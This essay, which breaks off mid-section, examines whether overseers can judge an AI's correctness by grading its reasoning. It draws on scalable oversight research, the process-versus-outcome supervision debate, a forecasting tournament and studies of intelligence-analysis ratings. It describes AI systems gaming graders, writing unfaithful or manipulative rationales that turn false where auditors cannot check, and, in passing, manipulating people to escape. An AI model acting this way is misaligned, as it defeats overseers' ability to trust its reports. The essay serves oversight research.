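# Can overseers judge an AI's correctness by grading the quality of its reasoning?

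## The question, and how graded reasoning is compared with correctness

Rationale-based evaluation means grading an answer by the quality of the reasoning offered for it, without knowing whether the answer is correct. Examiners and grant panels have always worked partly this way. The practice matters more with AI, because people now rely on AI systems for answers they cannot check. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI how likely a neighbouring country is to default on its debt within five years. The AI answers 15% and attaches two pages of argument about the bond schedule, past defaults in the region and the coming election. The ministry must decide this month whether to lend, and the official in charge has only those two pages to judge the forecast by. Waiting for the outcome would take five years, and even then a country that had kept paying would fit a forecast of 15% nearly as well as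 a forecast of 5%.

An overseer should give a two-page rationale no extra credit for being longer than a two-line one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, warns against taking the length of a rationale as evidence that the forecast is good. Whether the content of a rationale should count, and how much, is an empirical question. In some fields people have graded reasoning before learning the truth, so we can check how often the better-graded answers were right.

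The official's problem is a small case of what researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were using it more specifically to mean supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), Huyen compares this to a student having to mark the teacher's solution. The overseer is whoever decides whether to accept or reject the answer, and may be a person or another AI model.

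### The argument for supervising process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, makes the best-known case for looking at reasoning instead of results. Ought was then building an AI research assistant, Elicit. The essay places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole and supervise only on final results. The essay's example is MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. Its parts have meaningful names, such as the "dynamics network", but training tunes them jointly for reward, so they need not represent anything a person would recognise. At the other end are process-based systems, in which people break the task into steps they understand and supervise those steps directly.

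People already trust much work on the second basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. The essay's example of finding out whether iron supplements would help someone is closer to the ministry's forecast. The reader defines the question, searches for papers, excludes those that studied the wrong population or have a high risk of bias, and combines the rest. A supervisor can check each step without knowing whether iron helps.

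Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. First, for many of the tasks where help would be most valuable, such as forecasts over decades or policy decisions, outcomes to train on are missing or arrive too late. Second, where outcomes are available, a capable enough system will learn to game how they are measured. The developer wants good results but can only measure whether results seem good, so if corrupting the measurement is easier than doing the work, optimisation will eventually produce a system that corrupts it.

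They concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. Vision and language processing both began with structured systems, then moved to end-to-end ones that performed far better. They expect most real systems to fall somewhere between the two. Much of the progress since 2022 has come from rewarding outcomes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train reasoning models by rewarding the chains of thought that end in correct answers. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possibilities, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from graded steps. Steps can also be harder to grade than outcomes. Huyen points out that anyone can see who won a game of chess, but judging the strength of one move takes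 a strong player.

None of this helps the ministry, which has no outcome to learn from, so the part of the essay about missing outcomes holds up better against the objections than the part about performance. But Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to design the steps and understand each one, whereas the ministry has a document that the AI wrote, which may or may not describe any steps the AI took. Steven Byrnes makes a similar complaint in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He says the term blurs together a plan to audit what the AI prints out and a hope that the printout describes the only process going on inside the AI.

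### Three claims that need separate evidence

Overseers who judge an AI's correctness by grading its reasoning assume that good reasoning makes correct answers more likely, that raters can recognise good reasoning, and that the grades still indicate correctness after the AI has been trained to earn high ones. People tend to defend these assumptions together, though any one of them could be true while the others are false.

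That good reasoning goes with correct answers sounds close to a truism, and the data are less tidy than one would expect. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, gave AI agents questions about events that had already happened, hid everything dated after a simulated forecast date, and scored the answer, the sources and the reasoning separately. For reasoning they checked how many of the events that turned out to matter appeared in the agent's own diagram of causes. Letting agents search for evidence raised accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. Making them draw the causal diagram as well brought it down to 64.4%. Among the forecasts with diagrams, the correct ones did identify more of the important events and cite more relevant sources than the incorrect ones. So better reasoning went with better answers, but demanding more explicit reasoning did not produce them. (The yardstick is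 rough. A match required similar wording and a date within seven days, and agents found only about a tenth of the key events.)

Raters can fail to recognize good reasoning even where it is strongly linked to correctness. They may reward fluency, or disagree so much that the grade is mostly noise. A rater who happens to know the country's finances can also grade the 15% instead of the argument, and the grade's accuracy will then appear to come from judging the reasoning when it really comes from the rater's expertise. This matters particularly for scalable oversight, which assumes that the rater lacks that expertise.

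Most of the worry in AI safety rests on the claim about training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses the prospect of AI agents doing safety research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those they are least likely to catch. A record of catching errors before training is therefore weak evidence about the errors left afterwards. Byrnes expects explanations written for auditors to grow more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors cannot check. He thinks this is much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape, which seems right, but it is the problem that matters to an overseer who wants to know whether the answer is correct. A milder form of the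 same pressure occurs without training. If an AI drafts sixteen rationales and submits the one a grader model rates highest, it selects for whatever the grader gets wrong.

Most studies of human reasoning bear on the first two claims. Only a few settings involve pressure from rewards, including a forecasting tournament that rewarded people for how they reasoned and the training of models on graded steps in mathematics.

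### Proofs, evidence and reasoning written afterwards

How closely a grade for reasoning can track correctness depends on the kind of argument. In a deductive proof, true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion, so an overseer who has checked every step has also checked the answer. But a flawed proof can still reach a true conclusion, so a low grade doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

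The ministry's two pages are an empirical argument, so they carry no such guarantee. The AI could weigh all the evidence perfectly and arrive at 15%, and the country could still default. That should happen for about one in seven perfectly reasoned forecasts of 15%. Even flawless graders would therefore give high grades to some forecasts with bad outcomes, so a modest correlation between grades and outcomes does not necessarily mean the graders are bad.

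Empirical arguments can also contain errors that an overseer can't find by checking each step separately. Suppose the AI cites three reports that the country's reserves are healthy, and each report alone is three times as likely to appear if the country will pay as if it will default. Starting from even odds, three independent reports raise the odds of payment to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If all three repeat one press release, they count as a single report, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. An overseer who grades the paragraphs one at a time will pass all three in either case. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a central unsolved problem for scalable oversight. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge, was designed to break a claim into a deductive argument, and there is still no good method for recombining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

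The rationale may also have had little to do with the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer, and it often doesn't. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions that require opposite answers. One model tended to answer "no" both when asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. It compared hemispheres in the first case, and in the second argued that "south of" means little between continents. By the study's criteria, the share of pairs answered unfaithfully ranged from almost none for some reasoning models to 13% for one model.

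This hardly matters for a proof, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it, but it matters a great deal for an empirical argument. If the AI would have written two equally good pages in support of 60%, the quality of the pages it wrote for 15% is no evidence for 15%.

### The measures

Studies that compare grades with the truth report their results in a handful of statistics. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

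**Correlation** runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If raters grade 100 answers as well reasoned and 100 as poorly reasoned, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are correct, the correlation between grade and correctness is 0.2. With 80 correct in the first group and 20 in the second, it would be 0.6. A correlation of 0.2 is useful across thousands of answers, but someone who accepted every well-graded answer would still be wrong 40% of the time. Imperfect grading can weaken the correlation further. If the true quality of reasoning correlates at 0.5 with correctness, and grades correlate at 0.5 with true quality, then grades that carry no other information about the answer will correlate with correctness at only 0.25.

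**Cohen's kappa** measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 60 of 100 rationales good, they would agree on 52 by chance (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). If they actually agree on 70, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. If each rater instead calls 90 good and they agree on 84, chance agreement is 82, so kappa falls to 0.11 even though raw agreement rose. Low agreement limits how well one rater's grades can track anything else, including correctness. Under the usual assumptions, if two raters' grades correlate at 0.36, one rater's grade cannot be expected to correlate with anything above 0.6, the square root of 0.36. Averaging several raters raises that ceiling. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because raters can share a mistake.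 Huyen makes the same point about AI judges, which can be consistent without being accurate.

**The Brier score** is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If seven of ten events occur, a forecaster who said 70% each time averages 0.21, and one who said 90% each time averages 0.25, the same as someone who always said 50%. Some studies also add the squared error for the "no" outcome, which doubles every score. Because lower scores are better, a useful grade for reasoning should correlate negatively with the Brier score, unless the researchers have flipped the sign.

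**Discriminability and the decision criterion** apply when the overseer only accepts or rejects. Both come from signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) presents the theory as applicable to any area of psychology where people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Here the two kinds are right and wrong answers.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
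|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 80 | 30 |
| Overseer rejects | 20 | 70 |

Let H be the share of right answers accepted (0.80) and F the share of wrong answers accepted (0.30). The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.30) = −0.524. Then:

- discriminability, d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37
- decision criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16

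A d′ of zero means the overseer accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. The criterion records how much it takes to get an acceptance, whatever the overseer's ability to tell the two apart. Plain accuracy mixes them together, as three overseers with practically the same discriminability show:

| Overseer | Right answers accepted, of 100 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Accuracy | d′ | c |
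|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 20 | 75% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| As in the table above | 80 | 30 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Lenient | 90 | 47 | 71.5% | 1.36 | −0.60 |

The lenient overseer accepts more than twice as many wrong answers as the strict one, and its accuracy is 3.5 points lower. The distinction between criterion and d′ matters in practice because an overseer with a poor criterion can, at least in principle, learn to demand more before accepting an answer. An overseer with a low d′ who did the same would only be accepting fewer wrong answers at the expense of rejecting more correct ones.

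Published papers use different sign conventions for c. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, count acceptance as the "yes" response, as the formulas above do, so a higher c means a stricter overseer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, count rejection as the "yes" response, so a more negative c means a stricter overseer. From here on, a higher c always means a stricter overseer. Converting results like those of Chen and colleagues to this convention reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.

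H and F alone don't determine how likely an accepted answer is to be right, because that also depends on how often the AI is right. In the two-by-two table, half of all the answers are right, compared with 73% of the accepted ones (80 of 110). Suppose the same overseer then grades answers to 200 harder questions, of which the AI gets only 40 right. If H and F stay the same, the overseer accepts 32 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so 60% of the accepted answers are wrong.

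## A forecasting tournament that rewarded good reasoning, accuracy or both

An overseer who grades reasoning also gives the reasoner a target. Psychologists have studied how people respond to this in research on accountability. Under process accountability, people expect others to judge them on how they reached a decision. Under outcome accountability, they expect to be judged only on the result, and under hybrid accountability, on both. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but not always for the better.

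### Why laboratory studies favoured process accountability

Most of the early experiments favoured judging people on process. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research to that date, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes a literature that still favoured process fifteen years later. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) studied people who had already put money into a losing project. Those who expected to justify how they decided invested less additional money than those who expected to answer for the result, perhaps because answering for a result gives people a reason to keep defending their original choice.

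In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people estimate the attitudes of others. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which motivates the batter but gives no guidance. Their results were narrower than later citations suggest. As Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, process accountability did not raise overall accuracy. In one experiment it improved calibration, so that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. In the other it improved how well people's probabilities separated true cases from false ones.

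These tasks suited process accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, note that the experimenters knew the right answers and could specify a good method in advance, that luck played little part, and that nearly everything happened in a single session. Under those conditions a careful method improves results immediately, and someone who keeps looking for a better one may only be reacting to noise. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people guessed from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. The experimenters told them that guessing "honours" whenever at least two of the grades were A's would be right 70% of the time. People rewarded for accuracy abandoned this rule more often, and did worse. If the link between grades and honours had changed halfway through, their readiness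 to abandon the rule might have helped them.

Patil and colleagues raise two further doubts about the laboratory results. Experimenters usually told the process group that someone would ask about their reasoning, without saying what counted as good reasoning. People tend to think through objections from every side when they don't know what their audience wants. A written standard may lose this benefit, because it lets people simply supply what it asks for. The process group also often got an interview with someone apparently curious about their thinking, while the outcome group sometimes got only a bonus scheme, so friendlier treatment may explain some of the process group's advantage.

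The main dissent came from de Langhe, in *Contingencies* (2011), in a chapter written with Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga. In their first experiment, 131 students predicted how popular various simplified mobile phones would be with elderly buyers, and saw the true popularity after each of 120 predictions. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. For one group of students each feature added a fixed amount:

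P = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

where a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and the experimenters added a little random noise. For the other group they bent this number into a curve:

popularity = 7 − ⅔(P − 4)²

Phones in the middle of the original scale were now the most popular, so a feature that made one phone more popular made another less popular. Students who expected to justify their method made smaller errors on the additive task than students judged on accuracy. The two groups did equally well on the curved task. A second experiment with 87 students found the same pattern. On the additive task, the average error on a ten-point scale was 2.46 points under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability. De Langhe argues that having to explain oneself encourages people to work out a rule for each feature, which helps only where such rules exist. People can instead remember similar phones and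 how they sold, but process accountability did not improve their use of that method.

ERIM, the management institute where de Langhe wrote the thesis, concludes on its page about *Contingencies* that managers are justified in judging people by outcomes because most business problems are complex and nonlinear. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, since neither kind of accountability beat the other on the nonlinear task.

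Hoffmann and colleagues also scored the justifications, which brings their study closer to the overseer's problem. Their participants learned to estimate how poisonous various bugs were from four visible features. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. Explaining made no difference to accuracy, whether the features combined by addition or by multiplication. The quality of the explanations, which the researchers scored largely by how much information they provided, had little correlation with success at the task (−0.03 in one experiment and 0.16 in the other). With 49 and 55 people writing explanations, the experiments were too small to rule out a modest relationship.

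Some of the older results have also failed to replicate. *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) repeated the Simonson and Staw study twice, the second time with more people and a stronger manipulation, and found no effect of either kind of accountability. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) found no effect on loss aversion in two experiments. Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, that the field has few independent replications. The laboratory evidence for process accountability was therefore already fragile for simple tasks, and it revealed little about hard tasks that last for months.

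### How the tournament scored reasoning

Chang and colleagues ran their experiment in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could make forecasts on up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January or whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities with written justifications and could revise both until a question closed. Almost all had a university degree, and 39% had taken part the year before.

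The researchers assigned people at random to process, outcome or hybrid accountability, and to work alone or in a team. Everyone first took a 90-minute online course in a set of guidelines called CHAMPS KNOW. The first word covers reasoning about probabilities:

- **C**omparison classes: find out how often similar events have happened.
- **H**unt for information.
- **A**djust forecasts as news arrives and time passes.
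- **M**athematical and statistical models: use them where they exist.
- **P**ost-mortems: go back over past mistakes and successes.
- **S**elect effort: spend it on the questions where it will pay off.

The second word covers politics. Forecasters were to **K**now the power players, check the **N**orms and protocols of institutions, consider **O**ther perspectives such as popular movements, and allow for **W**ildcards. An AI using the guidelines to answer the finance ministry's question would start with how often countries with similar debts have defaulted, then look at who decides on repayment and what the bond contracts require.

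At the end of the course, participants learned how the researchers would judge them. The outcome group was told to maximise accuracy by any means it liked. The process group was told that only the quality of its forecasting process would count, so bad luck on a question could not hurt anyone's score. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process would count equally.

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it was based on forecasters' behaviour. The researchers used a statistical method to pick, from a long list, the habits that best predicted accuracy in three earlier years of the tournament. For people working alone, they chose four and weighted them equally: forecasts made per question, links included per justification, clicks on news stories within the site, and the number of comments a forecaster had marked as "key", meaning especially useful and based on the training. The forecasters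 learned roughly how the researchers had built this half of the score, but not which habits it counted.

The other half came from peers, who were forecasters from a separate part of the tournament. They had taken the same training and were not competing with the people whose comments they rated. They rated the key comments from one to five without seeing who had written a comment or what probability went with it. The rating was meant to reflect how useful the comment was for the rater's own forecast and how insightfully its writer had applied CHAMPS KNOW. On average, about eleven people rated each comment, and the researchers corrected for raters who were generally harsh or lenient. They also excluded comments that consisted only of text from a drop-down menu, about 60% of which came from a single forecaster.

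This design was more careful than most organisations could manage. Hiding the probability stopped raters from simply rewarding forecasts they agreed with, although a justification can easily reveal which way its author leans. Using about eleven raters removed much of the noise a single rater would have added. A later, larger analysis examines how well such ratings predict a forecaster's accuracy.

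### Accuracy was worst where only reasoning counted

Chang and colleagues averaged all the forecasts in each group on each day and scored the averages with the doubled Brier score. Lower is better, and always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The process group scored 0.33, the hybrid group 0.30 and the outcome group 0.28. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast that gave 59% to the actual outcome would score about 0.33, and one that gave it 63% would score about 0.28. The difference is modest but far too consistent across the 135 questions to attribute to chance.

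The outcome group's lead over the process group grew as each question approached its closing date, and it was larger on questions asked later in the season. The second trend was only just significant on the Brier score, but it was clear on a simpler measure, the distance between forecast and outcome.

The differences between individual forecasters were smaller. Members of the process group were slightly less accurate than members of the outcome group on the Brier score, but the difference was barely statistically significant. They were no less accurate on the plain-distance measure. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, although Chang and colleagues had thought process accountability might help at the start by sparing people beginners' mistakes. The process group fell behind only later. Hybrid forecasters matched outcome forecasters throughout.

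The weak effect on individuals may have become clearer in the averages because people rewarded for following the same guidelines make more of the same mistakes. The study did not test this explanation. Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions but leaves shared ones. An overseer who samples many rationales from one AI model would face the same problem.

The study also claims that any kind of accountability beats none, but this is harder to assess. A no-accountability group scored 0.41, against 0.28 for an outcome-accountable group on the same separate platform. Chang and colleagues say that the two groups were not well matched and that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the control condition. The no-accountability forecasters also had no training or feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since trained and untrained outcome-accountable groups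 elsewhere in the tournament scored almost the same, but feedback might. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability in general did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse. The researchers did randomly assign people to the process, hybrid and outcome groups, so the comparison among those groups does not have the control comparison's weakness.

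### More persuasive rationales, equally good revisions

The raters were forecasting the same questions, so Chang and colleagues could see whether reading a justification led a rater to change a forecast and whether the change improved it.

| What the author answered for | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts (lower is better) | Readings after which the reader changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
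| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and outcome | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

People judged on their reasoning wrote the most persuasive rationales, and readers also rated those rationales as more useful. But as a group, the people judged on reasoning made the least accurate forecasts. An official who had to choose between them and the people judged on accuracy by reading their rationales would have been inclined to choose the less accurate group.

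The process group's justifications changed readers' forecasts more often than the outcome group's did, and the extra changes seem to have been as useful as the rest. Across all three groups, 85% of the changes that readers made after reading a justification moved their forecast towards what actually happened, and the average gain in accuracy from a change was about the same whichever group had written the justification. If the 85% held in each group, a thousand readings of process-group justifications would have produced about 90 improvements and 16 changes for the worse, compared with 70 and 12 for the outcome group. If the extra persuasiveness had been empty rhetoric, the extra changes should have lowered the average gain, but Chang and colleagues found no sign of that. Explaining their reasoning seems to have helped forecasters pass on useful information without making their own forecasts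 more accurate.

The 85% counts in favour of rationales and is the study's most encouraging number for anyone who hopes to learn from an AI's reasoning, but it probably overstates how much the rationales helped. Forecasts tend to improve as a deadline approaches because less can still happen, so some of these revisions would have been improvements anyway. To estimate the rationales' own effect, we would need to know how often people improved when they revised for other reasons. The readers were also trained forecasters with views of their own, and they left their forecasts unchanged about nine times in ten after reading a justification. They only had to pick up a fact or two they had missed, whereas the official at the finance ministry wants a verdict on the 15% and may have no independent estimate to compare with the AI's two pages.

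### Would a better process score have closed the gap?

Chang and colleagues consider whether the guidelines were too weak, but point out that CHAMPS KNOW training had raised accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, and that in all three groups the people who reported using the guidelines more were also more accurate. Both points are fair, but neither shows that paying people to use the guidelines would help. Forecasters who look up base rates without being paid to may also be more careful in other ways, and paying people to look up base rates doesn't necessarily make them more careful in those other ways. Similarly, in *WorldReasoner*, better causal diagrams were associated with correct forecasts, but requiring AI agents to draw them did not help.

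One of the study's own comparisons also weakens this defence. Averaged forecasts scored 0.277 for trained outcome-accountable people and 0.269 for untrained ones. Chang and colleagues use this to show that training did not drive their results, but it also means that the guidelines did not detectably improve the accuracy of a group's averaged forecast in the year of the experiment. There was therefore little reason to expect that rewarding people for following them more closely would help much.

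The behavioural half of the score has a related problem. Frequent updating can directly improve a forecast, but a link in a justification mostly shows that its author had been reading. Once links earn points, people can add them without reading more. Keeping the list of habits secret gave some protection against this, but it would protect much less against an AI model in training, because the model would gradually learn from its rewards what the score counts.

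Slower feedback may also explain part of the gap. Outcome forecasters got new accuracy scores about three times a month, whenever one of their questions resolved. Process forecasters got scores monthly, and for the first three months the peer-rated half of their feedback consisted of examples of well-written rationales, without the ratings themselves. Chang and colleagues accept that detailed comments on each guideline might have helped. But the process group saw how every question it had forecast turned out, so it had much of the information it needed to learn from outcomes. It lacked an accuracy score and a reason to care about one. Since the gap widened over the season, the outcome group's advantage seems most likely to have come from learning from results.

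Other studies fit this reading loosely. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments and found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability. When they split the tasks by complexity, outcome accountability did better on the complex ones, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on the simple ones, by almost a full standard deviation. This is weak confirmation because 422 of the 1,080 participants came from the tournament itself, the results varied enormously even within each category, and Sharon and colleagues classed all of de Langhe's second phone experiment as complex although part of it used the additive task.

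### Rewarding reasoning and grading it

The researchers randomised the rewards, so the tournament best measured how a reward affects the person doing the reasoning. An overseer with a finished answer instead needs to know whether the higher-graded of two rationales is more often attached to the right answer. Among people who all face the same incentives, the better-rated forecasters could well be the more accurate ones, yet a reward for ratings can still raise everybody's ratings while accuracy stays the same or falls. A rating of four out of five is then weaker evidence of accuracy than it was before anyone was aiming for it.

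The study suggests that grades become less informative once people are trying to earn them, even though the pressure was mild compared with AI training. Volunteers received a score once a month for ten months. Accuracy did not collapse, and the hybrid group kept most of the persuasiveness with little or no loss of accuracy, which is one reason to consider hybrid designs for AI.

Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would keep its lead where outcomes are scarce. Their forecasters had more than 130 questions with clear answers and saw results every few weeks, which is close to ideal for learning from experience. The researchers think their findings apply best to moderately unpredictable events, such as those one or two years ahead. The finance ministry needs forecasts five years ahead. If it made ten such loans a year, it would need almost fourteen years to issue 137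 forecasts and another five to see the last of them resolve. In the meantime, it could give the same AI questions that resolve within months, but an AI that is accurate about next quarter's bond payments may still be wrong about a default in year four.

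## Rating intelligence analysis and choosing the better-argued answer

Intelligence agencies routinely face the finance ministry's problem. A forecast that a government will fall may take years to prove right or wrong, the facts that would settle it may stay secret, and a good warning can prevent the event it warned about. Careful analysts can also make wrong forecasts through bad luck.

*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes a 1951 review in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee checked 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers classed 25 as correct, three as wrong and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". They admitted that the committee had sometimes worded its judgments vaguely enough to leave a wide margin of error. The count also left out events the committee had failed to foresee, including the Berlin blockade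 and North Korea's attack on the South.

American estimates had the same trouble with wording. One from 1951 called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, often regarded as the founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what odds they took this to mean, and their answers ran from 20% to 80% (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*).

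Accuracy can still be measured, though intelligence agencies have mostly graded the reasoning instead. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* that US agencies could score their estimates without changing how analysts work, but that they don't do so systematically. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) extracted 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked experienced analysts to turn the wording into probabilities. A prediction market open to people across the intelligence community, in which trading sets the odds, was more accurate than the reports.

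### What the American standard asks for

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required common standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The revised text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards:

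- describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods
- express and explain uncertainty
- separate evidence from assumptions and judgments
- analyse alternatives
- show why the analysis matters to its reader
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier judgments
- make accurate judgments
- use visual material where it helps

The directive also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "very unlikely", which means 5–20% and would cover the AI's 15% chance of default. In its two pages, the AI would have to state the assumptions its forecast depends on, such as a bailout from abroad, and explain what would follow if they proved wrong.

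Each year ODNI's evaluators grade a random sample of reports from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard. According to Riehle, two graders score a report separately and then agree on a grade, which a third person reviews. They skip the accuracy standard because accuracy is too hard to determine. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs a similar process with graders from outside the division that wrote the report, so they may know little about its subject. These graders are in much the same position as an overseer reading an AI's rationale.

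### Training raters and pooling their scores

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018) that the system depends on three assumptions: evaluators apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They tested the first two using a set of reports on invented intelligence problems, each of which came with the information needed to solve it.

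In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students used a slightly simplified version of ODNI's rating scale to grade 27 reports, with three students grading each report. They had half an hour to study the scale but no training. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between reports with the total variation in scores and runs from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency). The combined scores of three students reached only 0.29 on this measure. Their correlation with ratings from experts on the research team was also 0.29.

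In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on grades for a practice report. Agreement then rose to 0.61, as did the correlation with the experts.

The evidence that agreement improved is weaker than it looks. The second experiment used the 13 reports on which the first group had agreed least, so some improvement was likely by chance. Students who trained together also graded the same report, so if one trio became generous and another strict, that difference would look like agreement about the reports. With only ten reports graded by three students, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.89. The closer match with the experts is stronger evidence, but the experts knew the problems and their solutions, so they may partly have been grading the answers.

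Training also helped unevenly. Afterward, students agreed more about whether a report explained its uncertainties, considered alternatives, addressed implications and used visuals well. They still disagreed substantially about how well it described its sources, whether its judgments were accurate and whether its argument was logical, all of which matter more.

In a larger study, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019, *Better Together*) gave 15 people with experience of marking essays two hours of training, then had each of them grade the same 64 reports over four days. The reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which is poor by the usual rule of thumb. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90.

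A standard formula predicts roughly this improvement. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters should have a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.366, the formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. Using three raters instead of one therefore raises the highest possible correlation between grades and correctness from about 0.60 to 0.78, but it doesn't remove mistakes the raters share.

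The raters complained that the scale encouraged them to give marks for the presence of a feature, even if the writer had handled it badly. One said that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another described a report that scored very well without answering the question. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, adds that when the marks are simply added up, high marks elsewhere can make up for terrible logic.

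Van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, suggests that raters start from full marks and deduct for faults. To confirm that a report has weighed the alternatives properly, a rater has to think them through, which can be as much work as writing the report. A competent rater may spot a serious error much faster. Deducting for faults seems a sensible way to reject bad work, but finding no faults is good evidence that a report is sound only if the rater would probably have noticed any that were there.

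### Choosing the better of two arguments

Raters can also read two arguments and pick the better one, instead of scoring each on a scale. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such choices favour correct answers. Teams of 5 to 21 people had 48 hours to solve problems ranging from syllogisms to working out where a photograph was taken. They wrote 279 rationales on 17 problems, averaging 162 words each.

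The raters were 218 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read a problem and then two teams' rationales, and chose the team that had justified its answer better. Three workers judged each of 1,915 pairs. The researchers did not tell the workers which answer was more accurate or how large the teams were. In a second study, six experts with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning judged pairs from nine of the problems, with two experts judging each pair.

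When one answer was more accurate than the other, novices chose its rationale 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%. Pairs of novices agreed on 71% of choices and pairs of experts on 81%. Because chance agreement is 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.41 and 0.62. The experts had an advantage because their set of problems was more suitable, but they still led 76% to 66% on the problems both groups judged.

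The averages hide large differences between those nine problems:
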